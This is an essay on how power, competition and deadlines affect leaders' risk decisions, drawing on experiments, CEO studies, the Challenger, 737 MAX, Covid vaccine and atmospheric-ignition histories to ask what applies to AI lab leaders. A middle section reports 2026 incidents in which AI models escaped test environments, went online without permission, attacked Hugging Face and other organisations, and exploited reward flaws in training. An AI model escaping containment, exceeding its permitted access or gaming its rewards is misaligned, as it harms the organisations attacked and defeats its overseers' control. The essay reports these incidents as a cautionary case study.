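Not every experiment with rewards agrees. Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022), in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, report that people in a state of power invested more and made riskier gambles than both a control group and people who lacked power. Their choices earned them points exchangeable for goods. They were also more optimistic, as Anderson and Galinsky's account predicts, but contrary to that account, they did not see less risk than people without power. The experiment had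 388 participants, under a quarter as many as Khademi's, so its estimates are less precise. Together, the two results suggest that power has a small effect in some settings rather than a large effect in all of them.

Even when powerful and powerless people really differ, the difference may be due entirely to the effects of powerlessness. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies published in 153 articles. In 257 of them (64%), researchers compared high power with low power without a neutral group. If the powerful take more risks in such a study, power may embolden people, powerlessness may frighten them, or both. Yet researchers attributed the result to high power in more than half of these studies and to low power in only 6%.

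The right comparison for a lab leader is the same person in an ordinary job, not someone under another person's control. Only 17% of the studies Schaerer and colleagues reviewed included high-, low- and neutral-power groups together. Having power and lacking it do not always have opposite effects. In two experiments that Schaerer and colleagues ran themselves, people with little power took less action than the powerful but were just as likely to treat others as a means to an end.

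### Leaders who stop listening

A leader who never changes their appetite for risk can still make worse decisions by ignoring what other people know. Researchers usually test this by asking someone for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise. The weight they give the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

If you first guess 100, an adviser says 140 and you settle on 110, you have given the advice a weight of 0.25. When you and the adviser are equally well informed and err independently, the best weight is 0.5.

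*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues, reports four studies. In a survey of working professionals, co-workers rated those with more power as less inclined to take advice. The other three studies were advice tasks, and the researchers manipulated power in two of them. Powerful people gave advice less weight, apparently because they were more confident in their first answer. In the last study, their final answers were also less accurate. This finding is closer to the critics' premise than greater risk-taking is.

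In experiments for *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012), Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found that most people gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice, but people who felt powerful discounted both. The same researchers studied teams in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013). When a team's formal leader felt powerful, the leader talked more, the other members shared less, and the team performed worse. Feeling powerful had this effect only in formal leaders, presumably because team members defer to a boss but not to a talkative equal.

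These two papers need more caution than the others. Harvard investigated Gino over four papers, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. Neither of these two was among the four, but that doesn't mean anyone has cleared their data. See and Morrison's work independently supports the finding on advice, while the finding on silenced teams depends more on the 2013 paper.

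A similar warning applies to *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), which Joris Lammers wrote with Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky. Stapel admitted in 2011 that he had invented data in many studies. Investigators did not find fraud in every paper he co-wrote, but readers can safely set this one aside because other researchers have used real money to test whether power corrupts.

Frank de Wit, Daan Scheepers and colleagues found in 2017 that people who saw their power as a responsibility took more advice than people who saw it as an opportunity. Requiring lab leaders to explain in writing each warning they reject may therefore make them listen more carefully, though no experiment has tested such a rule.

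### Leaders given real power over money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students power over one another's pay. In the first experiment, with 478 students, 162 randomly chosen leaders each chose one way to divide money with their followers. The selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points but cost the followers 60 in total, so it made the group poorer. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some leaders also had a fourth, more selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180.

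Leaders with one follower and three options made a selfish choice 39% of the time. Adding two followers raised this to 61%, adding a fourth option instead raised it to 59%, and adding both raised it to 78%.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers then made 168 of them leaders for 15 rounds and gave 72 of these leaders more power as the game went on. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but power still affected them.

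Bendahan and colleagues provide the strongest experimental evidence that power changes behaviour, because the power was real, it was assigned at random, and the payments were substantial, with leaders in the second experiment earning about $59 on average. They also found that power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, but that result comes from a single sample of 168 leaders and needs replication.

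It is less clear that power changed how the leaders thought. With three followers, the selfish option made each follower lose 20 points instead of 60, so a leader who disliked hurting any one person badly had less reason to avoid it. The fourth option tripled the leader's possible gain. Leaders might have responded to both differences without any change in how they thought. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) offers evidence that power over others weakens principled moral reasoning and so makes people more selfish, but calls this evidence only suggestive.

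Either explanation should worry people who depend on a lab's restraint. A risky launch resembles the selfish option because the leader gains a lot and the possible harm falls on very many people, most of whom the leader will never meet. But the students knew exactly how much others would lose from their choice, so the experiment concerns values and self-interest and does not show that powerful people misjudge probabilities.

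### Chief executives and heads of government

Field studies examine real companies and countries, where the stakes are higher than in lab experiments, but they lack random assignment. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira studied large American companies of the 1990s. They counted chief executives as powerful if, for example, they had founded the company, chaired its board or were the only manager on the board.

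Adams and colleagues found that companies with powerful chief executives had more variable results, with very good and very bad performance both more likely. Their explanation does not assume that power clouds anyone's judgement. Decisions that need several people's agreement usually end in compromise, whereas a chief executive who decides alone can carry out a good or bad idea in full.

Investors can tolerate this variability because they can own shares in many companies, but it is more serious when the worst outcome is irreversible. Suppose results follow a bell curve and a catastrophe happens when a result falls more than three standard deviations below the average. The chance of catastrophe is then about 0.13%. If one-person rule widens the spread by 20% without changing the average, the chance of falling below the same threshold rises to about 0.62%, nearly five times as high. These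 numbers are only illustrative, but they show how concentrated power could be dangerous even if powerful leaders judge as well as anyone else.

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for signs of overconfidence in how chief executives handled their own stock options. Chief executives' salaries, reputations and shares already depend on the company, so cautious ones would cash in valuable options when possible and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified those who kept holding such options as overconfident. On average, holding on earned these executives no more than a stock market index would have, which suggests that they weren't acting on knowledge investors lacked.

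*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that the odds of an overconfident chief executive buying another company were 65% higher than for other chief executives. Investors also reacted worse to these purchases, with the buyer's share price falling by about 0.9% around the announcement, compared with 0.12% when the chief executive was not overconfident. This is good evidence that some people in charge of large companies overrate their own plans. It doesn't show that being in charge made them do so, since they may have been just as confident when they were young.

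*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compared economic growth before and after 57 leaders died in office since the Second World War from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes. The timing of such deaths has little to do with recent growth. Countries often replace leaders in other ways because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after those transitions is weak evidence of the new leader's effect. Growth changed more than usual after the deaths, and the size of the change implied that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

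Leaders' effect on growth was strongest in autocracies, especially where leaders faced few constraints, and there was little sign of it in democracies. Courts, parliaments and parties seem to limit both the harm a bad leader does and the good an excellent one could do. Growth depends on many decisions over several years, so we can learn little from this result about how well any leader judged a particular risk.

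In *Hubris syndrome* (2009), David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson suggested that holding power can cause a personality disorder that usually fades once the person leaves office. They listed 14 symptoms, such as contempt for advice and a belief that only history or God can judge the leader, and required at least three for a diagnosis. After reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, they applied the diagnosis to David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

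This is weak as a diagnosis. Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and public records instead of examining anyone, and they knew how each leader's decisions had turned out. A refusal to listen can look like hubris if a war fails but like resolve if it succeeds. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher. They had no comparison group of equally ambitious people who never reached the top, and writers pay much closer attention to politicians' faults once they are in power. The list of symptoms may still help a leader's colleagues notice a change, but it cannot show that power caused it.

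### Risk-takers who win power

Powerful people may be unusual because of how they gained power. Bendahan and colleagues explain that they ran an experiment because power may corrupt people, but corrupt people may also seek power. The same problem applies to risk-taking. In *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025) found that people with a strong desire to dominate others were more likely to take risks and to expect them to pay off.

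Other people also help risk-takers rise. Van Kleef, Heerdink and colleagues (2021), in *No Guts, No Glory?*, surveyed Israeli voters three weeks before the September 2019 election and again afterwards. The odds that a voter had chosen a party leader were 34% higher for each standard deviation increase in the voter's earlier rating of that leader as a risk-taker. Voters may have rated leaders as risk-takers because they already liked them, so the survey alone cannot show that risk-taking won votes.

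Van Kleef and colleagues showed 149 Dutch students an invented online profile of a man named Steven. In one version his motto was "No guts, no glory" and he went downhill mountain biking. In the other it was "Better safe than sorry" and he took spinning classes. The students rated him for several leadership jobs, some that involved competing with other groups and some that involved cooperating with them. For the competitive jobs, the risk-taker scored 4.4 out of 7 and the cautious man 3.1. For the cooperative jobs, the difference was small and could have arisen by chance. A further experiment with American adults also found more support for risk-takers in competitive settings.

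If this holds outside the laboratory, a race both puts pressure on leaders and affects who is chosen to lead, because investors, directors and staff who believe they are in a race may prefer someone bold.

Luck can produce the same result without anyone preferring boldness. Suppose there are 1,000 founders, half bold and half cautious. Each bold founder has a 10% chance of building a giant company and otherwise fails. Each cautious founder has a 1% chance of building a giant and nearly always builds a modest business instead. About 50 bold founders and 5 cautious ones would end up running giant companies. More than nine in ten of those leaders would be bold, even though none of them had changed and most bold founders had failed. The survivors might also conclude from their success that they had excellent judgement.

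Voters did not choose the heads of the AI labs, so the Israeli survey applies to them only loosely. The example of the founders fits better, as does Amodei's remark about how random it is who ends up leading these companies.

### Remedies for each cause

If power changes people, limiting how long they hold it should help, and so should making them feel responsible. A fixed term would remove leaders before the habit of ignoring advice became too strong, and leaders who expected to return to an ordinary job might keep more of an ordinary person's outlook. On this view, the arrangements at Meta and Anthropic that secure founders' votes are a concern because they let the same people stay in control for many years.

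Term limits achieve much less if risk-takers are the people who win power, since the same process would choose another risk-taker. The remedy then is to change who gets chosen, or to give some authority to people who reached their position by another route. A board could look for directors who have turned down profitable risks. A regulator or a citizens' assembly would include people who never competed to run a technology company. But a board that always picked the most cautious candidate might lose useful inventions along with reckless ones.

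Limits on discretion help whether a leader became reckless in office or arrived that way. John Antonakis, one of Bendahan's co-authors, argues in Management Issues' *power corruption and testosterone* that organisations should restrict how much power and choice leaders have. A rule that two people with different incentives must approve a dangerous training run would remove the equivalent of the students' fourth option. Defenders of small groups can accept such a rule, since both people could be experts.

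### How far this reaches AI leaders

Nobody has tested the leaders of AI labs in any of these ways. They differ from the students in experience, stakes and the quality of their advisers. Unlike most chief executives, they also say publicly that their product could kill everyone.

Those statements fit poorly with the simplest version of the optimism theory. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 warning about extinction risk, which would be surprising if power had blinded them to danger. They could still be too optimistic about something narrower, such as their own company's ability to handle the danger better than a rival. Or they could judge the danger accurately and accept it because they value the rewards more than other people do. The experiments on corruption are more relevant to this last possibility than the experiments on risk are.

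The finding about variable performance probably applies best to AI labs, because it depends on how many people must agree rather than on how power affects anyone's thinking. The findings on advice plausibly apply too, since a lab's chief executive hears from specialists who know more about each test. Still, lab leaders have strong reasons to listen to good engineers, who can easily leave for a rival.

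A lab could get better evidence about its own leaders with fairly little effort. Before each major safety test, it could give executives and engineers the same information and ask them to write down the probability of each result. After a few dozen tests, it would know whether the executives were consistently too optimistic. Repeating the exercise as people were promoted would help show whether their estimates changed after they gained power or had been different from the start.

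## Inquiries into decisions made against a deadline

Experiments can show whether haste or power changes people's choices in general, but not how a release date changes what an engineer tells a manager. Official inquiries come closer to showing this, because investigators can demand documents and question people under oath. The best-documented cases are from spaceflight and aviation.

### The launch of Challenger

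The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but rubber springs into a gap more slowly when it is cold.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the night before the launch in detail. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, knew of the danger. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The boosters' O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, and more gas had leaked past them than on any other flight. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

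Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, but that night it had tried to prove they would fail and couldn't.

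Mulloy's famous remark is weaker evidence of schedule pressure than it seems. He said it was taken out of context, and that he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. The vice-president who mentioned the hats said such comments made little difference to him. The Commission also found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. But NASA had strained to fly nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. Shuttle managers already knew delays were unwelcome, and Thiokol's managers knew NASA was a major customer.

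The officials with the power to stop the launch never heard about the argument. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. Marshall's managers considered the matter settled and did not pass the recommendation on. After earlier O-ring damage, Mulloy had imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six consecutive flights without his superiors' knowledge. According to the Commission, nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference. NASA's several formal checks depended on the same few managers to report bad news.

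*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, they had come over several years to accept damage that the design was never meant to allow, which she called the normalisation of deviance.

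The Commission's own history of the joint supports much of her account. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight in 1981. The shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA and Thiokol repeatedly raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

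NASA had also postponed the launch the day before because of crosswinds. The same managers, under the same schedule, accepted a delay for a danger their rules covered, but they had no rule about O-ring temperature.

The two explanations are compatible, since schedule pressure may still explain why NASA never stopped flying to redesign the joint. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan herself warned of continuing schedule pressure at NASA. The explanations differ more in their remedies. More time would have helped if the deadline distorted the decision, but if managers no longer saw the damage as a warning, they needed limits set in advance or advice from people who had not got used to it.

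NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam strikes on earlier flights had caused no disaster. The official investigation compared the two accidents in a chapter of its report and reached conclusions much like Vaughan's. She wrote most of that chapter, however, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

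Boeing had designed the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a fuel-efficient airliner that Airbus announced in December 2010. Boeing fitted larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane, and it added MCAS because those engines changed how the plane handled. It wanted airlines' 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training.

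The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows how this commercial aim affected a technical decision. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact", so Boeing's staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

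People inside Boeing knew of the danger. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS, but the company kept a design that relied on one sensor.

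In March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

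People working on the MAX were well aware of its schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which Leverkuhn called an "excitement generator". Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor, raised safety concerns in 2018 and told the plant's general manager that the military would halt production in such circumstances. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

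The FAA's oversight failed, and the agency had delegated much of it to Boeing. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, checked for the FAA that designs met its requirements. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found four instances of representatives failing to pass important information to the FAA, though not all of these broke the rules.

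Delegation appeals to regulators because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have a similar advantage and a similar conflict of interest, because the labs it oversees will fund it.

Democratic staff wrote the House report. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the report relied too heavily on the general press, including for its finding about pressure from Airbus. But the minutes and the survey came from Boeing's own records, and the account of the clock came from Leverkuhn. A better objection is that Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo entered service in 2016 without a similar disaster. Competition therefore did not make Boeing's mistakes inevitable, though it may have made them more likely.

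The design also didn't make a crash inevitable. The day before the first accident, the same plane had the same fault, and a third pilot in the cockpit worked out how to switch off the system that MCAS was moving. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew lacked information that could have saved them.

The decisions after the first crash are harder to excuse. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and Canada had.

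### OpenAI's escaped models

In 2026 two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. These details come from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report based partly on the emails.

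Months later, models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other organisations. OpenAI published its own technical report in August. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

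OpenAI told the New York Times that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives' answer to the employees suggests otherwise, though it does not prove that the release date caused the attacks. The monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but the staff who saw the alarm misjudged it. More monitoring might have produced a clearer alarm, or another that staff dismissed.

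OpenAI's report also describes a technical cause. During training, models were sometimes rewarded after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can reinforce that behaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems in pre-release testing. Race pressure at all three companies could explain these incidents, but so could a danger that none of them yet understood.

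OpenAI then stopped some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, and it also delayed the release of its Astra model. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

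These pauses show that a lab can stop briefly while its rivals carry on, although the heads of the largest labs had said that none of them could slow down alone. In June OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm, but in September it stopped its most advanced work after limited internet access, which suggests it had learned something. The September pause began nine days before the New York Times report, so the report did not prompt it, but state investigators were already asking questions. Both pauses followed a failure, and neither lasted long enough to show what OpenAI would do if caution meant losing the lead.

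### Covid-19 vaccines

The companies that developed Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 were also racing one another, while the disease killed thousands of people worldwide every day. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The United States authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

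Much of the speed came from taking financial risks. Companies overlapped stages of development that they would normally have completed one at a time. They also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have thrown those doses away if a vaccine had failed. Governments bore much of the cost.

Independent boards monitored the main trials. Their members could see who had received the vaccine and who had received a placebo, and could recommend stopping a trial. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September after a volunteer became seriously ill, and Johnson & Johnson did the same in October. Both resumed after reviews.

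The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, wanted companies to follow at least half of a trial's participants for two months or more after their final dose. This guidance made authorisation before the election very unlikely, and the White House held it up. The FDA published it anyway on 6 October, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

The heads of nine companies had already pledged in September to seek authorisation only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The FDA was likely to demand such trials anyway, so the pledge added little to what the companies had to do. But it gave each company some assurance, of the kind players need in a stag hunt, that its rivals would not exploit political pressure to get ahead.

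Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants. Of the 170 who caught Covid-19 in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. But the trial could not rule out rare side effects. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700 (at 95% confidence). Doctors discovered rare cases of heart inflammation and blood clots linked to some Covid-19 vaccines only after millions of people had received them.

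The vaccines are good evidence that a race need not weaken safety checks if the people doing the checks don't answer to the people racing. Small groups of experts made the main decisions, so the vaccines are not evidence for wider public participation, and defenders of small groups could fairly claim them as a success too.

The comparison with AI is limited because regulators already knew how to test a vaccine. They could compare infection counts in two groups, whereas no agreed test shows that a frontier model is safe. Several vaccine makers could also succeed at once, so finishing second hurt them less than some AI labs expect it to hurt their own companies.

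### Hindsight and missing successes

Readers of an inquiry already know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. He then asked them how likely each ending had been, judging only from the earlier events. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had been told.

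The O-ring data show how hard it is to correct for this bias. During the teleconference, someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. But that argument compared only flights with damage. When the Commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is less than half of one per cent. People could therefore have found this evidence in time, although investigators who already suspected cold had a much better idea of where to look.

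Inquiries also can't show how often similar warnings come to nothing. Suppose that companies make 1,000 hurried launches, with these results:

| | Disaster | No disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gave a serious warning | 9 | 441 | 2% |
| Nobody did | 1 | 549 | 0.2% |

Although 98% of the warnings came before launches that went well, inquiries into the ten disasters would find that managers had ignored a warning in nine of them, and readers might conclude that such warnings are usually right. Disaster is still about 11 times as likely after a warning, and a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe may be a good reason not to launch. But a manager who has overruled many warnings without harm may understandably stop taking them seriously, as NASA did with the damaged O-rings.

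Hurried decisions that turn out well seldom lead to an inquiry. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, partly because the Soviet Union might get there first. It would be the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, which had engine failures on its previous test. The mission succeeded, and people usually remember it as bold. If the crew had died, investigators would probably have found that NASA was working to a deadline, competing with the Soviet Union and aware of the rocket's faults.

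Records of ordinary launches would help fill in the missing cases. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses, so researchers can study dangerous moments that ended safely. AI labs could similarly record each serious warning before a release, what managers did about it and what happened afterwards, even when nothing went wrong.

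## The archives on atmospheric ignition and the hydrogen bomb

Official inquiries mostly follow disasters, but archives also hold papers on decisions that turned out well or whose results people still dispute. Two decisions from the early nuclear age are well documented. During the Second World War, American physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. In 1950 President Truman had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic one. In both cases a few people decided in secret, believing that an enemy might get the weapon first.

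### Teller's question in 1942

In July 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer held a small meeting at Berkeley, California, to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among those present, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, and Teller wanted to use the bomb's heat to start it in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then asked what the same heat might do to the air.

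Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science writer John Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe said he did some calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought he had convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer when Oppenheimer returned.

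Compton and Oppenheimer discussed the danger at a lake in Michigan, where Compton was on holiday. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) draws on Compton's memoir, in which he recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that more work was needed to rule it out. Compton wrote that nobody should make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. Nautilus magazine dates the visit to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer travelled from the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. That is probably a mistake, since Bethe also remembered 1942 and Los Alamos did not open until spring 1943.

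The best evidence of what the physicists settled before Trinity, the first atomic test, is an official history of Los Alamos that the philosopher David Hawkins wrote soon after the war. Early in the project, the physicists assumed the most energetic reaction and the highest reaction rates that theory allowed, and still found that air at about 35 billion degrees Celsius would fall short of a self-sustaining reaction by a factor of 60. They expected a fission bomb to reach less than a hundredth of that temperature. Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

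The calculation had a gap because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the Trinity test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for Trinity. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference.

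Just before the test on 16 July 1945, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that Fermi was joking to relieve the tension, and that he himself worried only that the bomb might fizzle. But James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's overseers, recalled that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. He was a chemist, and like most of the people in charge, he had to trust the theorists' calculation. No known record shows that anyone raised the question of ignition with the President.

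### Energy gained and lost in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They imagined a region of very hot air and compared how fast it would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy.

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they normally fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires a very high temperature. The three physicists assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. They did not know how often collisions would lead to fusion, so they calculated for the worst case. In one version of the calculation, they ignored the repulsion and assumed that every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse.

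In the hot air, fast nuclei collide with electrons and speed them up, and the electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region.

The "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production. When it is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out. The factor falls as the temperature rises, because fusion speeds up. The physicists found that it dropped to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, still high enough for the reaction to die out. A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees Celsius, but Wiescher and Langanke say bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.

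A bomb would also have to heat enough air. In a small region, the particles produced by fusion would escape before passing on their energy, so the physicists calculated the requirements for a sphere nearly six metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 kilograms of uranium or plutonium, with all the energy going into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. The limited size of bombs was not a permanent safeguard, however, because fissioning 1,500 kilograms releases about 25 megatons (equivalent to 25 million tons of TNT), and the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb in 1961.

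The last part of the argument covers such large explosions. In a bigger fireball, X-rays would hit hot electrons on their way out and usually take energy from them, cooling the air even faster. The report's abstract concludes that this effect "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident at the end of the report. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and thought further work "highly desirable" because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

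Other scientists did that work. In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure these reactions, and its measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists who took the measurements why the government wanted the data. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. To ignite, the oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

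### Conflicting accounts of the risk

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, although in some retellings it appeared six months before the test and cleared the way for it. Later documents mention a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, and Hawkins's history shows that the laboratory had done similar calculations. But the physicists may not have had every part of the 1946 argument in July 1945.

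The best-known number in the story is even less reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but Buck's wording, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, and Bethe's later rebuttal both support three in a million.

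Compton may never have said this. Nautilus points out that many of his quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and doubts how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. LA-602 gives no probability of disaster, since it compares rates of energy gain and loss.

The story has lasted partly because it raises the question of who may set such a limit. If Compton did choose it, he chose it for everyone alive, about 2.3 billion people in 1945. A risk of three in a million would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, without counting future generations.

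Bethe's language became firmer over the years. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". By then he had the Oak Ridge measurements and hundreds of nuclear tests to support him, so the change was reasonable. But he may not have been as certain in 1942 as he later remembered.

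### When the calculation may be wrong

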